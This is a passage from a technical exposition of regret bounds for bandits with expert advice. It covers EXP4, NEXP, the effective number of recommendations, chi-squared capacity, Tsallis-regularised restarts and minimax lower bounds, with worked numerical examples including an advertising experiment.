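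Later work made this complication unnecessary. Eldowa and colleagues note that plain EXP4 has a regret bound of order √(ln N · Σₜ Sₜ), where Sₜ is the value of S in round t, and refer to Theorem 18.3 in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on bandits. In the loss-based proof, if S changes from round to round, the variance terms add up to (η/2) Σₜ Sₜ, so the sum replaces ST and the bound doesn't depend on the maximum of Sₜ.

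The learner doesn't need to know this sum in advance. It sees all the candidates' distributions before it picks an output, so it can calculate Sₜ at the start of the round and use the learning rate

ηₜ = √(ln N / (S₁ + … + Sₜ)).

The constant rises from 1.41 to 2, as it does for the standard bound when the horizon is unknown. With 50 bad rounds in the example, the average of Sₜ is about 2.5, and the bound on average regret is 0.026. NEXP's bound uses the worst round and is about 0.69 if G can be as large as T. Plain EXP4 needs neither the linear program nor the added expert.

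### The numerical comparison

McMahan and Streeter's worked example, with 10,000 outputs, 1,000 candidates and 100,000 rounds, also shows how much S could lower the regret bound. They set S to 20 and G to T.

| Algorithm | Quantity under the root, besides ln N | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| EXP4 | K = 10,000 | 2.178 |
| EXP3, with candidates as arms | N = 1,000 | 0.689 |
| NEXP | S = 20 | 0.097 |

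Of the three bounds, only NEXP's would be much use to someone deciding whether to rely on the learner. With the smaller constant from the loss-based proof, it would be about 0.053. The whole improvement comes from assuming that S is 20, a value chosen for illustration.

### The advertising experiment

McMahan and Streeter also tested the algorithms on a year of anonymised Google searches for a particular phrase, such as "canon 40d", a camera. They kept only searches where Google showed at least two advertisements and the user clicked at least one.

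They took about 200,000 training examples from the first nine months. Each example described a query and an advertisement and was labelled by whether the user had clicked. They trained 90 logistic regression models to predict the probability of a click from features of the text. The models differed in how strongly training penalised large coefficients and in which months of data they used. One might use all nine months and another only the latest.

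The models were then fixed and used as candidates on the remaining three months, which supplied 19,713 rounds. In each round, every model recommended the advertisement with the highest predicted chance of a click among those Google had shown. The learner picked one advertisement and received a reward of 1 if the user had clicked on it and 0 otherwise. K was 3,567, the number of different advertisements that appeared in those three months. S was 11, because Google showed at most 11 advertisements for a query. The best model earned an average reward of 0.649 per round.

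| Algorithm | Measured regret per round | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| EXP4 | 0.580 | 1.905 |
| EXP3, with models as arms | 0.143 | 0.303 |
| NEXP | 0.047 | 0.106 |

These are averages over 100 runs, with 95% confidence intervals narrower than ±0.004. NEXP's regret was about a third of EXP3's. Each algorithm's parameters came from theory, using the true values of S and G. NEXP also did better throughout when the comparison with EXP3 was repeated with parameters up to ten times as large.

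EXP3 learned little in 19,713 rounds. Its regret was 0.143 per round, and judging by the scale of the paper's plot, always following the worst of the 90 models would have given between 0.15 and 0.20. EXP3 updates only one model in each round, whereas NEXP updates every model that recommended the advertisement it showed.

The result for EXP4 is harder to interpret. With so many advertisements, the theoretical rate of uniform exploration is so high that EXP4 mostly showed random choices from the full 3,567. Almost none of these had appeared for the query, so they could not receive a click. EXP4 did best with exploration close to zero, where, according to McMahan and Streeter, it essentially followed a random model. But the learning rate in the original version of EXP4 is proportional to the amount of exploration, so with almost no exploration it barely learns. The experiment didn't test the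 version covered by the later bound, which has no added exploration and a learning rate based on S. It therefore shows that uniform exploration over thousands of advertisements works badly here, but not that a linear program is needed to avoid it.

The experiment also required simplifications. Calculating regret requires the reward of every advertisement that a model might recommend, but the data showed only whether users had clicked on the ones Google had shown. The experiment therefore treated those few as the only relevant ones, and the learner chose among them. A real system would choose from a much larger set and show several at once. The experiment also left out where an advertisement appeared on the page and the auction that normally determines its rank and price.

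The first of these simplifications affects S the most. Google's system had already narrowed the choice to at most 11 actions before the 90 models made recommendations, so S could not have exceeded 11 however much the models disagreed. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can exploit a small S, but weak evidence that separately trained models produce a small S without such a filter.

Uniform exploration can help. Baram, El-Yaniv and Luz used EXP4 to choose among three active-learning algorithms, which decide which examples a person should label next. The pool contained 215 to 8,300 examples, far too many for a good EXP4 bound with only three candidates. Yet on some problems the combination outperformed all three algorithms. McMahan and Streeter suggest that the randomly chosen examples may have provided training data that none of the algorithms would have requested.

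### One unsure candidate

McMahan and Streeter considered keeping uniform exploration but restricting it to outputs that at least one candidate recommends with positive probability, which seems simpler than NEXP's fix. This method is easy to analyse, and for deterministic candidates the number of such outputs is exactly S. But they point out that it fails as soon as one "unsure" expert puts a little probability on every output.

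Suppose there are 10,000 outputs and 1,000 candidates, and 999 of the candidates give the same output probability 1. The last candidate gives that output probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 9,999. The restricted rule has to treat all 10,000 outputs as recommended, although the last candidate almost always agrees with the rest. S rises only from 1 to 1.01. NEXP explores each output in proportion to the strongest recommendation for it, so the minimum probabilities of the 9,999 unlikely outputs add up to only 0.01α.

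Every language model that samples its answers is unsure in this sense, because its last step, the softmax, gives each token in the vocabulary a positive probability. Each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers therefore has some chance of appearing, including gibberish. Many developers remove the least likely tokens before sampling, but even two remaining options at each position leave more than 10³⁰ answers. Restricted uniform exploration would almost always draw text that no model was at all likely to write.

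In this case, S stays small however many answers are possible. For example, S is 1.05 for two models whose distributions over whole answers have a total variation distance of 0.05.

NEXP is impractical at this scale because its linear program has a variable for every output. EXP4 doesn't need the program, but its learning rate still depends on S, which is a sum over all possible answers. The learner can estimate S by drawing answers from the mixture p and averaging m(a)/p(a), since Σₐ p(a) · m(a)/p(a) = S. With ten equally weighted models, this ratio lies between 1 and 10, so 10,000 sampled answers to a prompt give S with a standard error below 0.05. The overseer doesn't have to judge any of them. With a billion candidates, the ratio can be as large as a billion, and a few rare answers may contribute most of S without appearing in the sample.

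## Can regret fall towards zero as the candidates become alike?

The bound √(2ST ln N) cannot go to zero, however similar the candidates are, because S never drops below 1. This hardly matters with a thousand candidates, but it does with two. Treating the two as the arms of an ordinary bandit gives a bound of about 1.67√T, and the bound based on S is still about 1.18√T even if they are identical.

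Part of the missing improvement is easy to get. If two candidates' distributions have a total variation distance of d, their expected losses differ by at most d in any round, so even a learner that follows one candidate throughout has regret of at most dT. This is often the best bound available for a short run, but it becomes useless in a long run because it grows in proportion to T. Ideally, a bound would grow only with √T and also shrink as the candidates become alike.

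Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice*, proved the first such bound for EXP4. They replaced S with

S* = Σₐ (maxᵢ πᵢ(a) − minᵢ πᵢ(a)),

which removes the probability that all candidates share. For two candidates, S* is twice the total variation distance, so the bound √(2S*T ln N) does go to zero as they converge.

With more candidates, S* can stay well above zero even when they are nearly alike, because it only discounts an output if every candidate might give it. Suppose there are 100 outputs and 100 candidates. Each candidate gives zero probability to a different output and spreads its probability evenly over the other 99. The total variation distance between any two candidates is only 1/99. But every output has zero probability under some candidate, so all the minimums are zero and S* equals S, about 1.01.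 Eldowa and colleagues (2024) replaced S* with a quantity that is about 0.01 in this case.

### The chi-squared capacity

The new quantity is built from the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σₐ (P(a) − Q(a))² / Q(a) = Σₐ P(a)²/Q(a) − 1.

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are the same. Dividing by Q(a) makes a given difference count for more on an output that Q rarely gives. If P sometimes gives an output that Q never gives, the divergence is infinite.

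Now put weights wᵢ on the candidates, and let p be the resulting mixture, as in EXP4. The average divergence of the candidates from their own mixture is

I(w) = Σᵢ wᵢ χ²(πᵢ‖p) = Σₐ Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a)² / p(a) − 1.

The chi-squared capacity C is the largest value that I(w) can take, or come arbitrarily close to, over all possible weights.

The name comes from information theory. Suppose someone picks a candidate at random according to the weights, draws an output from it, and shows an observer only the output. The candidates then act like a noisy communication channel, with the choice of candidate as the message and the output as the received signal. I(w) measures how much the observer learns about the candidate from the output, and C is its maximum over all weights. Engineers usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of P(a)/Q(a). The chi-squared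 version suits regret bounds because it is a variance, which is the kind of quantity the EXP4 proof needs to control.

C lies between 0 and min(K, N) − 1. It is 0 if the candidates are identical, since the output then gives no information about which candidate produced it. It is N − 1 if each candidate only gives outputs that no other candidate gives, since the output then identifies the candidate.

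The phrase "come arbitrarily close to" is needed because sometimes no weights reach the maximum. Eldowa and colleagues give an example that amounts to two coins, one fair and one that always lands heads. As the weight on the fair coin falls towards zero, I(w) rises towards 0.5. Tails becomes very rare, but it still identifies the fair coin with certainty. When the weight is exactly zero, I(w) drops to 0, since only one coin is left.

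I(w) already appeared in the EXP4 proof. When every loss is 1, the average of the squared loss estimates is Σₐ Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(a)²/p(a), which equals 1 + I(w). That average was 2.2 in the original four-output example, so I(w) is 1.2 at those weights.

### Why C is never above S − 1

Eldowa and colleagues prove two upper limits on C. To get the limit of S − 1, replace one of the two factors πᵢ(a) in I(w) with m(a), as in the proof of the bound based on S:

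I(w) ≤ Σₐ m(a) · [Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(a)] / p(a) − 1 = Σₐ m(a) − 1 = S − 1.

This holds for all weights, so it holds for C.

The other limit is the largest chi-squared divergence between any two candidates. The function 1/x is convex, so one over the average of several numbers is at most the average of one over each. Applied to the mixture, this means 1/p(a) ≤ Σⱼ wⱼ/πⱼ(a), and therefore

I(w) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ χ²(πᵢ‖πⱼ).

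The right side is a weighted average of pairwise divergences, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

Earlier work on similar problems used this largest pairwise divergence directly, but the divergence is infinite if even one output can come from only some of the candidates. This happens with the two coins, where C is 0.5, and with the 100 candidates that each avoid one output, where C is 1/99.

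For deterministic candidates, C equals S − 1. Every πᵢ(a) is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and I(w) is the number of distinct proposals minus 1 whenever every candidate has positive weight. Using C instead of S − 1 therefore helps only when candidates randomise.

### Subtracting the observed loss

The theorem concerns plain EXP4, with no change to the way it picks outputs or estimates losses. The idea is to analyse it with different numbers. After drawing output a, EXP4 gives candidate i the estimate ŷᵢ = πᵢ(a)ℓ(a)/p(a). Eldowa and colleagues subtract the observed loss from every estimate:

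ẑᵢ = ŷᵢ − ℓ(a) = (πᵢ(a) − p(a)) · ℓ(a)/p(a).

The learner does not need to do this subtraction. It would multiply every candidate's weight by the same factor, exp(ηℓ(a)), which cancels when the learner rescales the weights to sum to 1. The differences between the candidates' losses also stay the same, so the regret does not change.

The squares do change. In the original example, where the learner drew B and saw a loss of 0.6, the weights were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

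| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Weighted average | Weighted average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate ŷ | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Shifted estimate ẑ | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

The weighted average of the usual estimates always equals the observed loss, so subtracting the loss centres the estimates on zero. This lowers the average of their squares by the square of the loss, here 0.36, leaving the variance of the estimates across candidates.

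Averaging over all the outputs that the learner might have drawn, and using the fact that losses are at most 1, gives

average of Σᵢ wᵢẑᵢ² ≤ Σₐ p(a) Σᵢ wᵢ (πᵢ(a)/p(a) − 1)² = Σᵢ wᵢ χ²(πᵢ‖p) = I(w) ≤ C.

Without the shift, the same calculation would give 1 + C. That extra 1 is what kept the earlier bounds from going to zero.

The rest of the proof needs one adjustment, because the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 holds only for x ≥ 0 and shifted estimates can be negative. They are never below −1, since ŷᵢ is never negative and the observed loss is at most 1. If the learning rate η is at most 1, the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + (e − 2)x², which holds for every x ≥ −1, can replace it.

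The standard proof then carries over, with Ẑₖ as candidate k's running total of shifted estimates. The weighted average of the ẑᵢ is zero in every round, so the linear term drops out, leaving

−Ẑₖ ≤ (ln N)/η + (e − 2)η Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢẑᵢ².

The left side is the learner's total loss minus candidate k's estimated total loss. On average this is exactly the regret against k, so

Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + (e − 2)ηCT.

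If the learner knows T and C, and the best η is at most 1, this yields about 1.70√(CT ln N).

Eldowa and colleagues let the learning rate decrease over time, so that T need not be known. In round t it is

ηₜ = min(1, √(ln N / (eCt))).

Their analysis for changing rates has to allow for a weight growing by up to a factor of e within one round. This replaces the coefficient e − 2 with e/2, and the bound becomes

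Regret ≤ (ln N)/η_T + (e/2) C Σₜ ηₜ.

If T is at least ln N/(eC), each of the two terms is at most √(eCT ln N), because the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. In a shorter run the learning rate stays at 1, and the terms add up to at most 1.5 ln N. Either way,

Regret ≤ 2 max( √(eCT ln N), ln N ).

As C goes to zero, the term that grows with T vanishes, leaving a bound of 2 ln N on the total regret for a run of any length. The bound on average regret per round therefore goes to zero as the run gets longer. For two candidates, 2 ln N is about 1.4. If the two are identical, the simple bound dT is zero.

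The constant 2√e is about 3.30, while the bound based on S has a constant of 2 when T is unknown. The new bound is therefore lower only if C is less than S/e, or about 0.37S. Since C is at most S − 1, this always holds when S is below about 1.58. With more disagreement, the older bound may be lower.

The theorem also bounds only the expected regret. Eldowa and colleagues list a high-probability version as an open problem, because the high-probability bounds they know of still depend on K.

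### Two candidates

With only two candidates and a weight of r on candidate 1, the formula for I(w) becomes

I = r(1 − r) Σₐ (π₁(a) − π₂(a))² / (rπ₁(a) + (1 − r)π₂(a)).

Suppose there are two outputs. Candidate 1 gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and candidate 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.1, so S is 1.1. With equal weights the mixture is 0.85 and 0.15, and

I = 0.25 × (0.01/0.85 + 0.01/0.15) ≈ 0.0196.

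The maximum is at r = 4/7, where I is 0.02, so C is 0.02.

To bring the average regret below 0.01, the bound based on S needs about 30,500 rounds and the bound based on C about 1,500. (A target of 0.1 would be pointless here, because the candidates' losses never differ by more than that.)

C is so much smaller than the total variation distance because it depends on squared differences. Eldowa and colleagues show that for two candidates at distance d, C is at least d². It is also at most S − 1, which is d. Both ends of this range can occur, even at the same distance:

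| Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Total variation distance | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The regret bound can depend as much on how candidates differ as on how often they differ. In the top row, the candidates disagree slightly about two common outputs, and it is almost impossible to tell from either one which candidate produced it. In the bottom row, they disagree about a rare output that only candidate 2 gives. C is a hundred times as large there as in the top row, so the main term of the bound is ten times as large.

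We can approximate C without finding the best r, because C always lies between H² and 2H², where H² = ½ Σₐ (√π₁(a) − √π₂(a))² is the squared Hellinger distance. In the example with C = 0.02, H² is about 0.01.

### Candidates with favourites

Suppose there are as many candidates as outputs, and each candidate has a different favourite output. With probability ε a candidate gives its favourite, and otherwise it picks an output uniformly at random. At ε = 0 all the candidates are the same, and at ε = 1 they are the arms of an ordinary bandit.

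The favourite has probability (1 − ε)/N + ε. S is N times this, so S − 1 = ε(N − 1).

For C, the best weights are equal ones, which make the mixture uniform. Each candidate's favourite is then ε(1 − 1/N) more likely than in the mixture, and each of its other outputs is ε/N less likely. Squaring these differences, dividing by 1/N and adding them up gives

C = N · [ε²(1 − 1/N)² + (N − 1)ε²/N²] = ε²(N − 1).

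So C is ε times S − 1. The next table compares the bounds for 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.01. Any two of these candidates have a total variation distance of 0.01, so average regret cannot exceed 0.01 even if the learner learns nothing. The last column gives the number of rounds before each bound on average regret falls below 0.01.

| Bound depends on | Value | Regret bound | Rounds until it is below 0.01 per round |
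|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1,000 | 118√T | 138 million |
| S | 10.99 | 12.3√T | 1.5 million |
| S* | 10 | 11.8√T | 1.4 million |
| C | 0.0999 | 2.7√T | 75,000 |

The figures include the constants. The last row uses the larger constant for an unknown horizon, so the comparison slightly understates the advantage of C. The order of this bound is also close to the best possible for such candidates, since it matches a lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

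Even 75,000 rounds is a lot for a set of candidates that barely differ, and most of those rounds are needed because the learner sees only the loss of the output it chooses. If it could see the loss of every output, a different algorithm by Eldowa and colleagues would have regret at most √(2C_KL T), where C_KL is the ordinary channel capacity, based on the KL divergence. C_KL is never more than ln N, and in this example it is about 0.016, so the bound is 0.18√T and passes the same mark after about 330 rounds.

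### Uniform choices among M outputs

C does not always improve on S − 1 for candidates that randomise. Suppose each candidate spreads its probability evenly over some M of the K outputs, and every output belongs to at least one candidate's set. Every πᵢ(a) is then either 0 or 1/M, so πᵢ(a)² = πᵢ(a)/M. As long as all the candidates have positive weight, each of the K outputs contributes exactly 1/M to the sum in I(w). Hence

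C = S − 1 = K/M − 1.

With 1,000 outputs and M = 500, C is 1 no matter how many candidates there are, and there could be more than 10²⁹⁹, one for every way of choosing 500 outputs out of 1,000. Even with that many, exploration would be easy. The hard part would be the search among candidates, since ln N is about 690. The 100 candidates on which S* failed also belong to this family, with K = 100 and M = 99.

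### What the learner has to observe

Similar losses among the candidates are not enough to give these results. *Leveraging Similarities in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a bandit whose arms form a tree, with limits on how much the losses of related arms can differ. It proves that if the learner sees one loss per round, the worst-case regret is still of order √(KT), however tight the limits are. The losses of all arms can rise and fall together from round to round, and the learner cannot separate this shared movement from the small differences between arms by seeing one loss. Seeing the losses of two arms in the same round would help, because subtracting one from the other cancels the shared movement.

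EXP4 does better with one loss per round because it also sees which output it drew and knows how likely every candidate was to give it. Eldowa and colleagues consider a learner that doesn't see an output, but picks a candidate and observes that candidate's exact expected loss for the round. For the candidates with favourites, they prove that regret is at least of order √(NT), up to a logarithmic factor in T, for any ε above zero, provided T is at least N/(8ε²). This holds even though observing the expected loss removes the randomness of drawing an output.

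Suppose one output is better than the rest by some margin. A learner that sees individual outputs can look for the full margin, and picking the wrong candidate adds only ε times that margin to its expected loss, because the candidates mostly behave alike. A learner that sees only expected losses has to detect a difference of ε times the margin, while the variation in loss common to all outputs does not shrink.

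An overseer should therefore attach each judgement to a particular answer. An average score for each model would be less noisy, but it would lose the information that lets one judgement count for several models.

### Advice that changes from round to round

So far each candidate has had the same distribution in every round. A language model's distribution depends on the prompt, so the capacity can be different each time. Writing Cₜ for the capacity in round t, Eldowa and colleagues extend the result to

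Regret ≤ 2√(e ln N · Σₜ Cₜ) + ln N + √(eJ ln N),

where J is an upper limit on the capacity in any round.

The learner does not have to calculate a single Cₜ to achieve this. Its learning rate is

ηₜ = √( ln N / (ln N + e(I₁ + … + Iₜ₋₁ + Jₜ)) ).

Here Iₛ is the value of I(w) at the weights the learner had in round s, so there is no need to search over all possible weights. Jₜ can be any value that is at least Cₜ and never decreases, such as the largest S − 1 seen so far. A poor choice of Jₜ adds only the last term of the bound, which grows with T only if Jₜ does.

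The theorem also holds in a stronger form, with the sum of the Iₜ in place of the sum of the Cₜ. The Iₜ depend on how the weights change, and therefore on the losses. Eldowa and colleagues say it is unclear whether this form gives any improvement when the losses are easy.

Rounds in which all candidates agree now add nothing to the sum. Suppose 1,000 candidates give identical advice in 99,000 out of 100,000 rounds, and in the other 1,000 rounds each picks one of the same two outputs. Only those 1,000 rounds can cause regret, so the regret is at most 1,000. The bound based on the sum of the Sₜ is about 1,670, which is useless because it exceeds 1,000. It is this large because every round of perfect agreement still adds 1 to the sum. The bound based on capacity is about 285. A learner could get a similar benefit by skipping rounds of exact agreement, but using C also lowers the bound when the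 candidates almost agree.

The larger constant can outweigh this advantage when disagreement is common. In the earlier example, S was 2 in every round except the 50 with total disagreement. If the candidates are deterministic, the capacity is 999 in those 50 rounds and 1 in the rest. The capacity-based bound on average regret is then 0.035, compared with 0.026 for the bound based on S.

### When one candidate is consistently better

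The bounds so far hold for any sequence of losses. Far lower regret is possible if the losses come from a fixed distribution and one candidate is better than the others on average. Let Δ be the gap between the expected loss of the best candidate and that of the next best. For candidates whose distributions stay fixed, Eldowa and colleagues prove that EXP4, with a suitable learning rate, has regret of order

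C · log T · log(NT) / Δ.

This bound grows far more slowly than √T. The same learning rate also keeps the worst-case regret within order √(CT log T log N), so the learner does not have to know which case it is in. The losses need not be independent or identically distributed across rounds, as long as the same candidate stays ahead by at least Δ. If an adversary can upset this ordering by a total of B over the run, the bound increases by a term of order √(C log T log(NT) · B/Δ).

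The proof bounds regret from below and above in terms of P, the expected number of rounds in which the learner follows a candidate other than the best. Each such round adds at least Δ to the regret, so regret is at least ΔP. With a learning rate that depends on how concentrated the weights are, the variance analysis gives an upper bound of about G√P, ignoring a few smaller terms, where G² is of order C log T log(NT). Together, these bounds imply that √P is at most about G/Δ, so regret is at most about G²/Δ.

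Similar candidates make C small, which lowers the bound, but they also make Δ small, because two candidates at total variation distance d differ in expected loss by at most d. Since C is at least d², the ratio C/Δ is at least d. So as two candidates converge, this bound shrinks at best in proportion to d, even when C shrinks in proportion to d².

C/Δ can also fail to shrink as the candidates become alike. Suppose one candidate chooses between two outputs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the outputs have expected losses of 0 and 1, Δ is 0.1 and C/Δ is 0.2. If the losses are 0.5 and 0.6, Δ is only 0.01 and C/Δ is 2. The candidates are equally similar in both cases, but it is harder to tell which is better when the outputs have similar losses. Each mistake also adds less regret in that case, so the worst-case bound is usually the one to use.

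The logarithmic bound is useful only for extremely long runs because its leading constant is 36e², about 266. For the easier of these two cases, with a million rounds, its main term is about 11,400, while the worst-case bound from the earlier theorem is 388. The logarithmic bound falls below the worst-case bound only after more than five billion rounds. The learner may well do much better than these bounds when one candidate is clearly ahead, but the theorem does not guarantee it at realistic horizons.

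### Tsallis regularisation with restarts

The remaining factor to improve is ln N. When all candidates propose different outputs, C is N − 1 and the capacity bound is of order √(NT ln N), whereas the best algorithms for an N-armed bandit achieve √(NT). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) remove the extra logarithm in this case while keeping the dependence on capacity.

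Their algorithm uses the same loss estimates as EXP4 but turns them into weights differently. One can describe EXP4 as picking, in each round, the weights that minimise

η Σᵢ wᵢŶᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ,

where Ŷᵢ is candidate i's total estimated loss. The first term favours candidates with low estimated losses. The second, the negative Shannon entropy, favours spreading the weight around, which is called regularisation. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace the second term with the negative Tsallis entropy,

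(1 − Σᵢ wᵢ^q) / (1 − q),

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy again. At q = 1/2, a candidate's weight is 1/(ηŶᵢ + λ)², where the constant λ makes the weights sum to 1. Weights therefore fall with the inverse square of the estimated loss instead of exponentially. A candidate that looks bad after some unlucky draws keeps more of its weight, and the learner keeps testing it. The algorithm sets q close to 1/2 when the candidates disagree so much that they resemble separate arms, and closer to 1 when there are many candidates but little disagreement.

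The right q and η depend on the average capacity over the whole run, C̄, which the learner cannot know at the start. So it begins with a low guess and checks the guess after every round:

1. Calculate I(w) for the round at the current weights.
2. Add up these values since the last restart and divide by T.
3. If the result is more than twice the guess, discard all the loss estimates, make the weights equal again and raise the guess to at least double its old value.

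The learner doesn't need the capacity to run the check, but it does need to know T. I(w) is at most C in every round, so the quantity in step 2 cannot exceed C̄, and the learner never raises its guess too far. With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 rounds and an average capacity of 1, it restarts at most about 14 times.

The resulting regret is of order

√( C̄T · (1 + ln(N / max(C̄, 1))) ),

plus a term of order ln N. This is never worse in order than the capacity bound for EXP4 or than Kale's worst-case bound, which Chase and colleagues have since shown to be optimal.

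The logarithmic factor improves only if C̄ is above 1. When the candidates are nearly alike, max(C̄, 1) is 1 and the factor is 1 + ln N, no better than before. So the new algorithm helps most when the candidates disagree a lot.

It also has very large constants. Written out in full, the theorem bounds regret by

38e √( C̄T ln(e²N / max(C̄, 1)) ) + 46e ln(e²N) + 1,

plus the base-2 logarithm of C̄T/ln(e²N) when that is positive. The two constants are about 103 and 125. With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 rounds and an average capacity of 1, this comes to about 0.99 per round, only just below the point where it would be vacuous. The bound for EXP4 with the adaptive learning rate is 0.028.

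More disagreement does not close this gap at any realistic scale. The leading constant is about 31 times that of EXP4, so the logarithm would have to shrink by a factor of nearly 1,000 to compensate. That would take more than 10⁸⁵⁰ candidates, almost all with different proposals. The constants come mainly from the analysis of the restarts. When the learner tunes the same weighting rule to min(K, N) in advance, the constant is 2√e, the same as in the capacity bound for EXP4. A tighter proof may reduce the constants, but for now plain EXP4 has the stronger numerical guarantee.

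## How close are these bounds to the best possible?

The guarantees so far are upper bounds on the regret of particular algorithms. A lower bound shows that, for every algorithm, some sequence of losses and recommendations makes its regret at least a certain amount. If an upper and a lower bound have the same order, they give the order of the minimax regret, and a better algorithm can improve only the constant.

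### How a lower bound works

Suppose there are N candidates, each of which always proposes its own output, and every loss is 0 or 1. In the baseline case, both values are equally likely for every output. In each of N other cases, a different output has a slightly lower probability of loss 1, namely 1/2 − Δ. A learner that can't tell which of these N cases it is in will mostly pick the wrong output, and each wrong pick adds Δ to its regret.

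Detecting a bias of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² flips of the same coin, and in T rounds the learner can flip each of the N coins only T/N times on average. If Δ is about √(N/T), the learner often fails to find the biased coin, and its regret is of order ΔT = √(NT). With 10 coins and 100,000 rounds, each coin gets 10,000 flips on average. The average of 10,000 fair flips typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.005, so a bias of 0.005 is easy to miss, and missing it adds about 500 to the regret.

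The proofs measure how hard two worlds are to tell apart by the KL divergence between the distributions of everything the learner would see in each. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence is small, the learner behaves almost the same way in both worlds, so it must do badly in at least one of them.

### The worst-case rate

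Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studied a learner that may consult only M of the N candidates in each round. If it consults all of them and N is at least K, his upper bound is 4√(KT ln(8N/K)). The logarithm depends on N/K, the number of candidates per output, whereas EXP4's bound has ln N. His lower bound for this case is only of order √(KT) when N is large, with no logarithm of N.

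Seldin and Lugosi raised the lower bound to order √(KT ln N / ln K) in 2016. Seldin sketches the construction in his lecture notes, using m = ln N / ln K separate bandit problems that you can think of as successive blocks of T/m rounds. Each block has its own best output, and for every possible list of best outputs, one candidate recommends exactly that list. With 10 outputs and 1,000 candidates, there are three blocks. Each block forces regret of order √(KT/m), so the m blocks together force regret of order √(KTm).

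Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their lower bound could not be raised, which would have meant that a better algorithm than Kale's was still to be found. For 1,000 outputs and a million candidates, the factor multiplying KT under the square root is 13.8 for EXP4, 6.9 for Kale's algorithm and 2 for Seldin and Lugosi's lower bound.

In 2024 two papers proved a lower bound of order √(KT ln(N/K)) for learners with restricted access to the advice. In *On the Minimax Regret for Contextual Linear Bandits and Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ito (2024) considered a learner that must choose a candidate before seeing the round's recommendations. In the version by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, the environment then draws an output from the chosen candidate, and the learner sees only the distributions of the candidates that could have produced that output. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduced the question to one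 that Chen, He and Zhang (2023) had already answered in *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits*. In that problem, the arms are divided into groups, and pulling one arm reveals the losses of its whole group.

EXP4 and Kale's algorithm both work under this restriction, because their loss estimates use only the candidates' probabilities for the output that was drawn. A learner that chooses among language models faces much the same restriction, since it cannot list a distribution over 10⁵⁰⁰ answers.

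Chase and colleagues ruled out the remaining possibility, that a learner could do better by studying the advice before it chooses. Their proof divides the candidates into about K/2 batches, each with its own two outputs. In every round, exactly one output in each pair is correct. Every candidate picks one of its batch's two outputs at random, except one candidate that is right with probability 1/2 + ε.

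Exactly one of a batch's two outputs is wrong, so one observed loss reveals the loss of every candidate in the batch. Each batch is therefore a full-information problem with n candidates, where n is about 2N/K. Even so, the learner needs on the order of ln n / ε² rounds to tell whether the batch contains the special candidate, because until then the luckiest of n guessers looks just as good. After τ rounds, the KL divergence between a batch with the special candidate and one without it is at most ((1 + 4ε²)^τ − 1)/n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is below 0.1 after 460 rounds, so any test's probability of reporting a special candidate differs by at most about 0.22 between the two cases.

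The batches are unrelated, so the learner must search them one at a time, which takes on the order of K ln n / ε² rounds. If that is more than T, the learner usually doesn't find the special candidate in time and loses on the order of ε per round. The largest ε for which this happens is about √(K ln(N/K) / T). The total regret εT is then of order √(KT ln(N/K)), which matches Kale's upper bound up to a constant factor.

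A learner that sees the advice first could visit a batch only when its recommendations happen to be revealing. To prevent this, the adversary redraws a batch's advice only after the learner picks one of its outputs, so the adversary is adaptive, meaning it reacts to the learner. Chase and colleagues conjecture that the same bound holds against an oblivious adversary, which fixes everything in advance, but the conjecture is open. The distinction matters for ordinary bandits, where *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) proves that a bound holding with probability 1 − δ must be of order √(KT ln(K/δ)) against an adaptive adversary, while √(KT ln(1/δ)) is enough against an oblivious one.

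So for N ≥ 2K and T ≥ K ln(N/K), the minimax regret is of order √(KT ln(N/K)), and Seldin and Lugosi's conjecture was wrong. EXP4 is close to optimal in the worst case. With N = K², its bound is higher than this rate by a factor of only √2. The result doesn't determine the constant, because the lower bound in the proof has a constant of 1/100,000 and the upper bound has one of about 3.3.

The lower bound also concerns only the worst set of candidates. In the construction, the candidates together recommend practically every output in every round, so the effective number of recommendations, S, is about K. Much lower regret might be possible when the candidates agree more.

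### Lower bounds that track agreement

Eldowa and colleagues prove lower bounds that depend on the capacity C, for three families of candidates whose distributions stay fixed.

**Two candidates.** For any two candidates and any algorithm, some sequence of losses makes the regret at least

√(CT) / (13√2) ≈ 0.054 √(CT),

provided T is at least about 0.43/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance. The proof gives output a an average loss of

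1/2 − Δ · (√π₁(a) − √π₂(a)) / (√π₁(a) + √π₂(a))

in one world, and the mirror image of this in the other. Outputs that candidate 1 favours are slightly better in the first world and slightly worse in the second. The effect is largest for outputs on which the candidates' probabilities differ most in proportion. If candidate 1 gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and candidate 2 gives them 0.8 and 0.2, most of the difference in loss falls on the rarer output.

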